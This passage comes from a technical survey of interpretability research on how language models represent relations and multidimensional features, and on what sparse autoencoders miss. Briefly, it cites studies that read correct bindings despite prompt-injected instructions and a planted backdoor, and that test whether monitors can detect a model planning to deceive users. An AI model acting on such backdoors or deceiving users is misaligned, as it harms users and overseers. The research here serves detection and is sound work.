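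The decoded propositions also matched the text more closely than the model's answers did in three settings designed to distort those answers: malicious instructions in the prompt, a backdoor planted through training, and gender stereotypes. So the activations can contain the correct relation even when the output does not. Feng and colleagues also report that the binding subspace has a causal role as well as being readable.

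The method depends on each type of attribute in the task going with only one relation. If the probes find a country, for example, the relation must be "lives in". In "Alice hired Bob", both participants are people, so the probes would also have to detect who hired whom. Feng and colleagues leave this kind of role binding to later research.

A later study, *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026), looks for a subspace that holds such bindings across a longer discourse. The subspace's position varies with context, but a translation brings the versions into closer agreement, and its structure persists when the discourse is shuffled. The study also used the subspace to read out that the CEO in a text was female, contrary to the stereotype. A shift that varies with context could cause problems for an SAE, because its decoder offset, b_dec, is the same for every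 text.

### Pointers and lookbacks

Binding IDs describe how a model marks the pairs in a text. They don't explain how the model finds the right answer to a question, including what the last token's activation contains during the search.

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied how Llama-7B tracks which object is in which box. They gave the model texts that put seven objects in seven labelled boxes, then had it complete a sentence such as "Box F contains the". They found a set of 72 attention heads that matched the full model's accuracy of 66% even with all other heads replaced by their average output. Guessing would give 14%, and random sets of 72 heads gave virtually zero.

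Prakash and colleagues found that these heads carry the position of the correct object in the text, rather than the name of the box or the object. They compared pairs of texts in which each possibility predicted a different answer after a swap. Only the last group of heads uses this position to find the object's token and fetch the word, so until then the final token holds a pointer to "apple" rather than the word itself. The same circuit accounted for at least 88% of the performance of three fine-tuned versions of the model.

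Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, found a more elaborate version in much larger models. They ran their main experiments on Llama-3-70B-Instruct and repeated them on models with 14 and 405 billion parameters. Each model read stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink, and had to report what one character believes a container holds.

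The model first gives each character, container and drink an ordering ID that records whether it came first or second. It copies the character's and container's IDs to the drink's token, which also holds the drink's own ID. When the model processes a question about a character and a container, copies of their IDs reach the final token. Attention compares these with the copies on the drink tokens and retrieves the matching drink's ID. A second comparison uses that ID to find the drink's token and retrieve the word. The researchers call each comparison a lookback because a later token holds a pointer and attention searches earlier tokens for a matching address.

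The clearest evidence comes from swapping activations at the final token. In one example, the correct answer to the original story was coffee, the second drink mentioned, and the answer to another story was tea, the first drink mentioned there. Copying the final token's activation from the tea story into the coffee story at layers 34 to 52 changed the answer to beer, the first drink in the coffee story. This result makes sense if the activation contained "first drink" rather than "tea", and the model then looked up the first drink in the coffee story. From about layer 56 onwards, the same kind of swap produced the other story's answer, here tea, in all 80 test cases. The model therefore retrieves the drink between layer 52 and about layer 56.

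The drink's token in these stories holds more of the relation than a token does in the basic account of binding IDs, because it records which character and which container the drink belongs to. But it records them as "first character" and "first container", so one still has to look at Bob's token to learn that the first character is Bob.

Linear probes can also read ordering IDs without any intervention. In *Gradient descent finds parametric manifolds*, jackransome added random padding to separate a person's order from the token's position, then trained linear probes on the name tokens and recovered the order with 98% accuracy. This informal blog result covers one style of prompt, but it supports the view that these labels recur from text to text.

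### Three ways to find the same answer

Order alone becomes less reliable when a text contains many pairs. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on up to 20 groups of related items. It considered three kinds of pointer. A positional pointer indicates which group to look in. A lexical pointer contains the word in the question, such as "Ann", and leads to the item grouped with it. A reflexive pointer leads directly to the answer token.

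Copying one activation between two texts can distinguish the positional, lexical and reflexive pointers. Suppose the original text is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea" and the question is what Tim loves. In the second text, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The researchers copy the final token's activation from the second text into the first, at the last layer before the model retrieves the word. If the model follows the positional pointer, it answers "jam", because Ann is in the second group of the second text and jam is in the second group of the original. If it follows the lexical pointer, it answers "ale", which Ann loves in the original text. If it follows the reflexive pointer, it answers "pie", which Ann loves in the second text. If the copied activation has no effect, it still answers "tea".

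With 20 groups, the positional pointer decided the answer for the first and last groups but only about 20% of the time in the middle, where it became less precise. Many of the remaining errors there pointed to neighbouring groups. The models compensated with the other two pointers. Which one they used depended on word order, because a transformer of this kind can pass information only from earlier tokens to later ones. In "Tim loves tea", the token for "tea" can receive a copy of "Tim", so a search for "Tim" can find "tea". Because the token for "Tim" can't receive a copy of "tea", the models relied on the reflexive pointer to answer who loves tea.

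Because a reflexive pointer is easy to mistake for the answer itself, Gur-Arieh and colleagues repeated the swap with an answer, "cod", that did not appear in the original text. When they made the swap at the layer before retrieval, the model did not answer "cod", which is consistent with the activation holding a pointer with nothing to point to. When they made the same swap one layer later, the model answered "cod".

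They then wrote a formula that adds up the three pointers, with a broad peak for position and sharp peaks for the other two. On Gemma-2-2b-it, the formula's predicted probabilities had a similarity of 0.95 to the model's, on a scale from 0 to 1. A formula with a single exact position scored 0.44, while giving every answer the same probability scored 0.50. When the researchers inserted filler sentences, the mix of pointers persisted at first, but by 10,000 tokens of filler the lexical pointer had weakened and the positional pointer had become less precise for the earlier groups.

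An SAE might learn a latent for a positional pointer, such as a pointer to token 7, but its meaning would change with the text. A lexical pointer to Ann could be an echo feature meaning "find what goes with Ann", which an SAE might learn if Ann appears often enough.

### Syntax as distance between tokens

Hewitt and Manning (2019) found a matrix M that recovers parse trees from BERT's activations. A parse tree links each word to the word it depends on. If tᵢ and tⱼ are the activations for two words, ‖Mtᵢ − Mtⱼ‖² approximates the number of links between them. According to Wattenberg and Viégas, this result holds in a middle layer of BERT.

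Squared distances can encode a tree exactly. In "ducks chase capybaras", for example, both nouns depend on the verb. If "chase" is at the origin and each link has its own perpendicular unit vector, then "ducks" is at (1, 0) and "capybaras" is at (0, 1). The squared distance is 1 between each noun and the verb, and 1² + 1² = 2 between the two nouns, which matches the number of links in each case. The same construction works for any tree, given enough dimensions. Each word's position is the sum of the link vectors on its path from the top of the tree, so subtracting one word's position from another's cancels the links their paths share and leaves only the links between them.

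Ordinary distances would not work if, for example, a verb has three dependents. Each dependent is one link from the verb and two links from the other dependents, so the verb would have to be the midpoint of all three pairs at once, which is impossible for three separate points.

The relation here is found only by comparing tokens. Rotating all of a sentence's points together doesn't change the distances between them, so the formula does not require any direction to have a fixed meaning across sentences. BERT might still use consistent directions for particular kinds of link, and an SAE could then learn them, but this can't be determined from the distances alone. The evidence is also weaker than for binding IDs. Finding M requires sentences with known parse trees, and a good fit shows that the activations contain the tree but not whether BERT uses it.

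### Would a dictionary of directions capture any of this?

The experiments on binding IDs, pointers and syntactic distance used swaps, probes and fitted subspaces. They did not check whether an SAE keeps the same information, so the false negative that Wattenberg and Viégas described is only an inference from how the models store relations. A direct test would be to train an SAE on the activations for Alice, France, Bob and Thailand, then check whether its latents carry the binding IDs and whether the model still pairs people and countries correctly when it receives only the SAE's reconstruction.

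The closest SAE result is more favourable to dictionaries. The SAEs that Zhang and McCoy trained without labels learned latents for many combinations of word and role, such as "actor as subject". But they trained these SAEs on one vector per sentence, which for the language models was the activation at the final full stop. By that point the model has gathered the sentence's words and roles in one place, so an SAE can find a relation there without comparing tokens. Success on that task is therefore little evidence about how SAEs handle IDs spread over several tokens.

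Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, tested another kind of dictionary, the J-lens. It assigns each word in the model's vocabulary a direction in the residual stream, chosen because activity along it tends to make the model more likely to output that word. They wanted to know whether a monitor that reads these directions could distinguish "the model plans to deceive the user" from "the user plans to deceive the model", which contain the same concepts and differ only in who deceives whom.

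One study used sentences about pairs such as a doctor and a nurse, and varied the grammar so that word order did not reveal who was acting on whom. In three models with 12 to 27 billion parameters, linear probes on the sentence's last token identified the roles with 98–99% accuracy. The study then approximated each activation using at most 16 J-lens directions. Probes on this approximation scored only 57–59%, where guessing gives 50%, while probes on the remainder scored 95–98%. Nonlinear probes also failed to identify the roles reliably from the J-lens part.

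This looks like dark matter in Wattenberg and Viégas's sense, since the roles are easy to read from the full activation but nearly absent from the part that the meaningful directions describe. However, a random subspace of the same size did only slightly better, at 59–64%, so much of the loss may come from keeping so little of the activation. J-lens directions account for only 6–7% of the variance. An SAE trained to reconstruct activations would normally keep far more, so its result could be quite different.

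The high scores on the full activation also depend on using the same nouns in training and testing. Probes trained on two of the noun pairs and tested on the third scored 28%, which is worse than guessing. Dawlah and colleagues attribute this reversal to their probe setup. Probes at the noun's own token did transfer to new nouns, but with only 59–64% accuracy. The near-perfect scores therefore don't show that there is a general direction for "the one who acts". Additive binding would also lead to poor transfer, because the directions for "doctor as actor" and "driver as actor" can be nearly perpendicular, but it would not by itself explain a score below chance.

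The interventions gave mixed results. Pushing activations along a fitted role direction shifted the answers in two of the models, but it changed the pairing no more than control pushes did. A separate check on the strength of the editing method failed in all three models, so the edits may have been too weak. Removing the ten most active J-lens directions at the noun's token had a clear effect in one model, the instruction-tuned 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Its accuracy fell from 99% to 74% on who did what but stayed at 92% on a control question about the participants' professions. Removing a random subspace of the same size caused almost no damage specific to binding. At least in that model, the J-lens directions contribute to binding even though a probe can barely read the roles from them.

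## What happens to features that are not single directions?

Binding links separate items, such as Bob and Thailand. But even a single concept can be hard to fit into a list of directions. The days of the week, for example, form a cycle, and placing them along a line separates at least one pair of neighbouring days.

### The circle of weekdays

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for features that need several dimensions. They grouped latents with similar decoder directions in SAEs trained on each model, rebuilt the activations from each group's latents alone, and plotted the result along its axes of greatest variation. In GPT-2, one group placed the days of the week in order around a circle, and others did the same for months and for years of the twentieth century. Mistral 7B had circles for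 days and months. The circles usually appeared on the second and third axes. The first axis reflected how strongly the feature was active, which also set the circle's radius, so the whole shape is closer to a cone.

Any two unrelated features also span a plane, so Engels and colleagues needed a test for features that really belong together. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its axes splits it into parts a and b in one of two ways. The parts may be statistically independent, so that

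p(a, b) = p(a) p(b)

as latitude and longitude might be. Or the feature may be a mixture of cases that never occur together, at least one of which needs fewer dimensions, as when each breed of dog has its own direction.

Real activations rarely meet these conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measured how close each group came. To test for independence, they estimated how much a point's position on one axis reveals about its position on the other, and took the lowest value over all rotations. To test for mixtures, they looked for the line that passes close to the largest share of the points. Seven days spaced around a circle look irreducible on both measures, because a position on one axis leaves at most two possible positions on the other, and no line passes through more than two of the days. Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the three circles ranked 9th, 15th and 28th on a score combining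 the two measures. The researchers found few other multidimensional features they could interpret, and they don't know why.

They also checked whether models use the circles by asking questions such as which day is two days from Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143 right. They then moved the activation at the day's token to another day's place on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. Tests with points at other distances from the centre suggested that Mistral uses the angle to identify the day. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 of 49 weekday questions correctly, so a model can have the circles without being able to calculate with them.

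### Linear without being one-dimensional

The circle contradicts the claim that every feature has a single direction. It leaves intact the claim that features combine by adding and scaling, which Olah considers the more important of the two. A weekday's contribution to the activation can be written as

a(cos θ · u₁ + sin θ · u₂)

where u₁ and u₂ are perpendicular unit vectors, the angle θ gives the day, and a gives its strength. This vector can be added to those of other features, and increasing a makes the weekday stronger without changing which day it is. For a fixed θ, such as Tuesday's, the expression describes an ordinary direction, so a probe for Tuesday works as before. In his note for Anthropic, Olah describes such a feature as a continuous collection of rays, and expects most interpretability work to adapt to it with little change.

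Olah writes that if features did not add and scale, it would be "back to the drawing board" for basic questions such as how to interpret weights. A weight matrix W satisfies W(x + y) = Wx + Wy, so when an activation is a sum of features, a researcher can work out what the matrix does to each feature separately. If features combined in some other way, a researcher who knew how the network handles "Tuesday" and "train" separately could not work out from this how it handles both together, even before the next nonlinear step. Engels and colleagues agree that their circles are linear in Olah's sense.

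Olah also asked what distinguishes a multidimensional feature from several one-dimensional features in the same subspace. He suggested that continuity would be evidence for a multidimensional feature. For example, if a model placed midnight on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday, positions between the days would be meaningful. Engels and colleagues found a hint of this in Mistral 7B, where "very early on" moved a day's activation towards the previous day and "very late on" moved it towards the next.

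### Spokes, and sums in base ten

More recent experiments suggest that the space between the days is empty. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, drew a smooth closed curve through the average activations for the seven days in Llama-3.1-8B, then moved activations around it in equal steps at layer 2. The model's output changed little near each day and quickly between days. They also measured how strongly layer 28 responds to small changes at layer 2. The response was weakest along seven spokes, one running outwards through each day.

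Gupta and colleagues looked for inputs that would fill the gaps between days on the circle. Adding a clock time to a sentence rotated the day's activation by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" rotated it about as far. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's prediction of a train's departure time by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it the same distance along a direction outside the weekday plane changed the prediction by one to two hours, so the model represents the time of day outside that plane. Sentences that expressed uncertainty between two days moved the activation towards the centre along one day's radius, not around the circle towards the other day.

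If this is right, seven ordinary directions describe the weekdays completely, apart from their order. The irreducibility scores can't rule that out. Seven separate directions count as a mixture under the strict definition, because each lies on its own line. But the practical score depends on the share of points that one line can hold, which stays low with seven directions. Gupta and colleagues warn that weekdays are discrete, so a concept such as colour might behave differently. They are also unsure whether low sensitivity reliably identifies the states that a model uses.

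The circle also seems to matter less for arithmetic than the first experiments suggested. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B computes the month six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. They identified the part of the layer 18 activation that holds the sum and copied it between prompts. Copying it from "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer "February" about as reliably as it answers such questions normally. Copying it from questions about months into ordinary sums produced the expected number, or that number plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and never produced a month. Feucht and colleagues could not reliably find a circle for the answer at the final token until layers 22 to 25, after the model had done the addition.

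The addition does involve circles, but not circles of days or months. The model represents a number n by points of the form

(cos(2πn/T), sin(2πn/T)), with T = 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100

On the circle with T = 10, for example, 4 and 14 share a position, so the position represents the last digit. Feucht and colleagues trained probes for these circles only on ordinary sums, then used the probes to steer answers about months, weekdays and hours. They had to enlarge the circles tenfold, which they take as a sign that these features alone may not fully control the answer.

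None of this contradicts the intervention results of Engels and colleagues, who edited the circle at the token that names the starting day. Their edits changed which day the model started from, but did not establish that the model reaches the answer by rotating around the circle.

### How a sparse autoencoder covers a curve

In this research, a manifold is a curved, low-dimensional shape such as a circle. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on points from a circle of radius 1. The loss kept falling slightly as they added latents, until there were dozens. The sparsity penalty can explain why. If n latents are evenly spaced around the circle, the SAE needs coefficients that add up to 1/cos(π/n) to exactly rebuild a point halfway between two neighbours. This sum falls from 1.41 for four latents to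 1.08 for eight and 1.009 for 24, so adding latents reduces the penalty. The SAE therefore tiles the circle with latents that each respond to a short arc.

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) describe the same pattern in a large model. They studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text, which requires tracking the number of characters since the last line break. The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, and capturing 95% of their variance takes six dimensions, even though a linear probe, which reads a single direction, predicts the count very well (R² = 0.985).

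The dictionary came from a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE, with 10 million latents. Ten latents cover the curve. One responds to counts of roughly 35 to 55, another to counts of 45 to 65, and for most counts two are active at once. Together, the ten latents reconstruct the curve closely, with slight kinks. The model uses this representation. Deleting the six-dimensional subspace substantially hurt the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break, and replacing the count encoded there with a different one changed whether the model broke the line.

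To detect the end of a line, attention heads rotate the curve for the current count until it lines up, at a certain offset, with a similar curve for the line width. Describing this computation in terms of latents is less compact because it requires many small interactions, which Gurnee and colleagues call a "complexity tax". They still found the dictionary useful, because they had made little progress with probes and swaps before they looked at its latents.

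Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish several ways an SAE can represent a manifold. In capture, a small fixed group of latents spans the whole manifold, and their strengths vary along it. In shattering, different latents cover different stretches, with almost no overlap. In dilution, many partly redundant latents overlap, and no compact group accounts for the manifold. On synthetic data with known manifolds, capture worked best when the SAE used about as many latents per input as the data required, and got worse with fewer or more.

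On layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers tested five SAE designs and kept only SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance. For each manifold, they added latents one at a time, choosing the most helpful each time, and measured how much of the manifold the group could reconstruct. Reconstruction levelled off only once the number of latents was well above the manifold's number of dimensions, as expected from dilution. For the manifold of years, most of the SAEs had some latents that responded to the last digit, and so activated every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade. An SAE like this can have low reconstruction error even though no single latent or small group of latents represents "year".

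Tiling could also take up latents that the SAE would otherwise use for rarer features. Michaud and colleagues modelled this by assuming that the i-th most common feature has frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and that the loss on a feature with n latents is proportional to n^−β. If β is smaller than α, the number of features found by an SAE with N latents grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, ten times as many latents would find only five times as many features. In one simulation, a single very common manifold took up so many latents that an SAE with 100 million of them found only 3 million features.

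It is unclear whether this happens in practice. The value 0.05 comes from SAEs trained on hollow spheres, where every point is the same distance from the centre. When Michaud and colleagues let the distance vary, the SAEs stopped benefiting from extra latents after about two per dimension. Real features probably do vary in strength, as the cone of weekdays did. The researchers consider this the strongest argument that the problem doesn't occur, but they leave the question open because nobody knows the frequencies or shapes of features in real models.

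### The arrangement of the latents

An SAE might provide a latent for each weekday, but its output is an arbitrarily ordered list of latents and their strengths, so it does not show that Tuesday comes between Monday and Wednesday. Researchers can look for this arrangement afterwards by comparing decoder directions, as Engels and colleagues did, but the training loss does not ensure that it is easy to find.

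Jake Mendel argued in 2024 that the geometry among latents lies outside the superposition hypothesis. That hypothesis explains how a network can store more features than it has dimensions, and why it would limit interference. It doesn't by itself explain why the models arrange the days of the week in calendar order. Suppose the seven days occupy seven evenly spaced directions. Shuffling which day has which direction leaves the set of overlaps between directions unchanged. It also leaves the total interference unchanged if only one day is active at a time and all seven are equally common. The training data may explain the order. Gupta and colleagues cite a study by Prieto and colleagues showing that correlations in the data can produce cyclical arrangements, which would make the order a product of superposition combined with the statistics of language.

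If the arrangement matters, researchers need a way to recover it from an ordinary dictionary. Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures of similarity between latents, using the top three latents for each of three manifolds (colours, days and temperature). Similarity of decoder directions, the measure Engels and colleagues had used, failed to sort the nine latents into the right groups. Two latents that cover distant parts of a curve can point in quite different directions. Measures based on which latents are active together worked better, including one borrowed from physics, the Ising model:

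p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

Here sᵢ is 1 if latent i is active and −1 if it isn't, and hᵢ accounts for how often it is active. The coupling Jᵢⱼ measures how strongly latents i and j tend to be active together or separately, after accounting for the other latents. Latents that jointly span a manifold should have positive couplings, and latents that cover separate stretches of one should have strongly negative couplings, so either kind can reveal that latents belong to the same manifold.

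Applied to a full dictionary without labels, the method recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and a new one for measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues still call such grouping a workaround, because latents that respond to several things blur the pattern. They would prefer dictionaries whose basic units are manifolds, but the five current SAE designs they compared don't provide this.

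### When magnitude carries the information

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) describe onion representations, which depart further from the linear picture. They trained small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time into a single vector, to memorize and repeat up to nine random symbols. The smallest networks represented each symbol by one direction and its position in the sequence by the size of its vector.

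Suppose, with invented sizes, that the first item has size 1, the second 0.1 and the third 0.01. The sequence duck, capybara, duck then becomes

1.01 v_duck + 0.1 v_capybara

A duck in third place adds 0.01 to the duck's coefficient. For three-item sequences of ducks and capybaras, the possible coefficients for the duck are 0, 0.01, 0.1, 0.11, 1, 1.01, 1.1 and 1.11. Every second value corresponds to a sequence with a duck in third place. No single threshold separates these values from the rest, so a linear probe can't read the third item. The network reads the sequence one item at a time. It outputs the item with the largest coefficient, receives that output as its next input, removes that occurrence of the item from the vector, and repeats the process.

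The vector meets only half of Olah's definition of linearity. It is still a sum, but scaling a symbol's vector changes the symbol's position in the sequence rather than how strongly it is present. An SAE could find the duck's direction and still mislead anyone who read the latent's size as intensity. It could also miss the third item with almost no increase in reconstruction error, since that item contributes only about 0.01% of the squared length in this example.

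To test the hypothesis, Csordás and colleagues learned one vector per symbol and a scale for each position. To replace a symbol, they added the difference between the new and old vectors, multiplied by the position's scale. Networks with 64 dimensions then produced the correct edited sequence 87% of the time. In the same networks, edits that assumed a separate subspace for each position never worked, and edits based on pairs of neighbouring symbols worked 1% of the time. With 1,024 dimensions, the edits that assumed separate subspaces worked every time. The smaller networks may have too few dimensions for separate subspaces, because representing every symbol at every position separately would take nearly 300 directions, while the onion representation needs only 30.

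Onion representations suit a task that needs items strictly in order, and Csordás and colleagues did not look for them in transformers. The researchers point out that large language models also have to fit very many features into a limited space, so they might learn similar codes, but this is speculation.

### Is everything a direction?

Csordás and colleagues offer the onion as a counterexample to what Lewis Smith called the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks represent all concepts linearly. The weak form holds only that they represent some concepts this way. Probes and SAEs have provided plenty of evidence for the weak form but much less for the strong form, because methods designed to find directions will mostly find directions. The weekday circle refutes the strong form only if "linear" means one-dimensional. The onion also refutes it in Olah's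 sense, but so far only for small networks on one artificial task.

Smith argued in 2024 that the strong form could be wrong, and there are reasons to doubt it even without more counterexamples. A network may need intermediate variables, such as a count of how many times it has repeated a step. Such a variable might have a direction, but we would learn little about it from the texts that activate it, because its meaning depends on the procedure that uses it.

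A network's behavior may also reflect knowledge that the network doesn't represent explicitly. A chess program can move its knights correctly without an internal variable for the rule, if the rule is implicit in how the program's parts work together. The same could be true of facts. Olah infers from Claude's knowledge of San Francisco that many features are missing, but this inference is only as strong as the assumption that each piece of knowledge has its own feature.

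## How many features does a sparse dictionary miss?

In his 2024 note for Anthropic, Olah used San Francisco's coffee shops and street intersections to make a rough estimate of how many features are missing. He presumed that each neighbourhood contains at least a hundred such shops, streets and parks. If each of them has its own feature, and if the rest of Claude's knowledge is like its knowledge of San Francisco, the model has at least a hundred times as many features as the 13 million in Anthropic's SAE, apparently the largest of three trained on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. That would be at least 1.3 billion, although Olah gave only the ratio and thought it was probably higher.

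Anthropic found a similar gap for London boroughs. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all of them and name tens of streets in many, but the largest SAE had latents for only about 60% of them. This comparison doesn't require guessing how many items there are, but like Olah's estimate, it assumes that the network has a separate feature for each item.

### Does every fact need its own feature?

Claude must have different activations for two coffee shops at some point if it can answer questions about one and not the other, but neither shop needs its own direction. A network could identify New York City by combining two broader features, "large city that isn't a capital" and "in New York state". A thousand features taken three at a time give about 166 million combinations, so the number of things a model can tell apart is weak evidence of how many features it has.

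Intersections are an even weaker basis for estimating the number of features. A city with 1,000 streets has 499,500 pairs of streets, and a model might be able to identify which pairs cross. It could do this with 1,000 street features if its weights stored which streets meet. Whether two streets cross would then appear in the activations only when someone asked about them.

Olah's premise has some support. If later layers often use facts about one particular item, a dedicated direction lets them detect the item with a single inner product. Anthropic's larger SAEs also had latents for rarer concepts, as one would expect if the model already had those features. But a larger SAE might also assign a latent to a frequent combination of broader features, so this evidence is inconclusive.

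*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a LessWrong discussion, approaches the question through capacity, citing theoretical work and memorization experiments which suggest that the number of things a model can store grows with the square of the size of its residual stream. Guesses in the discussion put Sonnet's residual stream at about 8,200 or 12,000 dimensions, whose squares are 67 million and 144 million. Both are well below Olah's figure of 1.3 billion, but the argument can't rule that figure out, because a growth rate leaves out a constant factor, which could easily be ten or twenty.

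### Rarer concepts need larger dictionaries

Anthropic researchers also measured how rare a concept can be before an SAE is likely to miss it. They chose 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They counted how often each concept's name appeared in text similar to the SAEs' training data, then looked for a latent that specifically represented the concept.

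The three SAEs had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, but many of these were dead, meaning that they never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens. The dead share rose from 2% in the smallest SAE to 35% and then 65%, so the largest had only about 12 million live latents. In each SAE, the frequency at which a concept had an even chance of having its own latent was slightly below

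1 / (number of live latents)

For the largest SAE, this is a little less than once in 12 million tokens. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with roughly a billion live latents.

Training compute grows faster than the size of the dictionary. If an SAE needs a fixed number of examples to learn each concept, then finding concepts a hundred times rarer takes a hundred times as much data, as well as a hundred times as many latents. Compute grows with the product of data and latents, so it would increase about 10,000 times. Anthropic expected that finding all the features, in all layers, would take much more compute than training Claude.

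The rule comes from one model and from concepts with one-word names. Counting words also introduces errors, since "lead", for example, is both an element and a common verb. The SAEs' training text closely resembled Claude's own, so the experiment can't separate two explanations for a missing latent. The concept may have been too rare in the SAE's training text for the SAE to learn a latent, or too rare in Claude's for Claude to form a feature.

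Later dictionaries have not all been larger. The crosscoder that Gurnee and colleagues used on Claude 3.5 Haiku has 10 million latents. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a separate SAE for each of many sites in the Qwen3 models, with dictionaries of 16,000 and 65,000 latents for the smallest model. If Anthropic's rule also holds here, even a dictionary with 65,000 latents would probably lack a latent for most concepts that appear less than once in 65,000 tokens.

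### Recall in board games

An SAE's recall is the share of the network's features that it finds. Measuring this directly requires a list of those features, which nobody has for a language model such as Claude. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) therefore used two small transformers that had learned chess and Othello from lists of moves alone. Linear probes could read the position of the pieces from these models' activations almost perfectly, which gave the researchers a list of properties that a good dictionary should contain, such as "there is a knight on f3". The list had 768 entries for chess and 128 for Othello.

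Their first measure, coverage, looks for a single latent that detects each property. It uses the F1 score,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is precision, the share of the latent's activations for which the property is true, and R is recall in a narrower sense, the share of positions with the property in which the latent is active. Coverage is the F1 score of the best latent for each property, averaged over all the properties.

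The second measure, board reconstruction, tests latents in combination. Using 1,000 games, the researchers found every latent that indicated some property with a precision of at least 0.95. In 1,000 other games, they predicted that a property was present whenever any of its latents was active, and computed the F1 score for the whole board.

| | Chess: coverage | Chess: reconstruction | Othello: coverage | Othello: reconstruction |
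|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best SAE | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Best SAE, model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |

The two measures give very different impressions of how much the SAEs missed. Suppose one latent is active exactly when there is a knight on f3 and White has castled, and White has castled in 30% of the positions with a knight on f3. The latent's precision is 1 and its recall is 0.3, so its F1 score is 0.46. If other latents cover the remaining positions, board reconstruction finds the knight every time, although no single latent means "knight on f3". Much of what is missing by the coverage measure is therefore split across several latents.

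The SAEs had 4,096 or 8,192 latents for at most 768 properties, so a shortage of latents doesn't explain the low coverage. The larger SAEs still did better, but the usual measures of reconstruction and sparsity didn't reflect the improvement.

A low score can also mean that the network doesn't represent the property. Shi and colleagues point out that even linear probes had F1 scores below 0.95 on 6 of 15 chess strategy concepts, and the SAEs did worst on those same concepts. High scores can also be misleading. At the model's first layer, where probes find little information about the board, an SAE still scored 0.52 on reconstruction when the test included pieces that had not left their starting squares.

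### Recall in synthetic data

Researchers can avoid doubts about what the network represents by generating the activations themselves. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses 16,384 synthetic features, each a random direction in 768 dimensions. Each activation is a weighted sum of an average of about 34 features, so the linear representation hypothesis is true by construction. Some features are much more common than others, some tend to occur together, and 10,880 of them form trees in which a feature can be active only when its parent is, just as something can be a dog only if it is an animal.

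The standard test uses SAEs with 4,096 latents, on the grounds that SAEs for language models also have fewer latents than the model has features. Even if every latent matches a different feature, 12,288 of the 16,384 features have no latent. Rarity alone can't explain why these features are missed, because even the rarest feature appears in about 1 in 2,000 samples, or around 100,000 times in the 200 million training samples.

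The main scores don't account for these 12,288 features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso match each latent to the feature with the most similar direction, then measure how well the latent detects that feature. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) includes an artificial SAE that has the exact directions and strengths of the first 4,096 features. This SAE scores a perfect 1 even though it misses three-quarters of the features.

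Real SAEs fell short even on this easier test. The best design reached an F1 score of about 0.88, while probes trained with labels on the 4,096 most common features averaged 0.974. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute part of the problem to the shortage of latents, because an SAE can reduce its reconstruction error by mixing several features in one latent. Better reconstruction can therefore accompany worse recovery of the features. A design that chooses its latents one at a time explained the most variance but matched the true features poorly. As the researchers packed the features into fewer dimensions, it explained more of the variance, but its latents became worse detectors.

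SAEs can also miss features when they have enough latents. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports 200 training runs on synthetic data with only 256 features, and none recovered them all. A feature counted as recovered if a latent's direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with the feature's direction. The average share recovered was between 0 and 3.6%, depending on the settings. At a looser threshold of 0.90, the best of five sparsity penalties in one comparison recovered an average of 23 features (9%). Most of the other features had a latent that pointed only roughly in their direction, so the number of missing features depends heavily on how close a match has to be.

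Better training can recover some of these features. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) compares several SAE designs before and after changes meant to keep latents from going dead. The changes substantially improved recovery, and a new method called BeFOND did better still, including on rare features. The comparison used a single random seed for the modified designs and did not hold sparsity constant, so it doesn't show which change helped.

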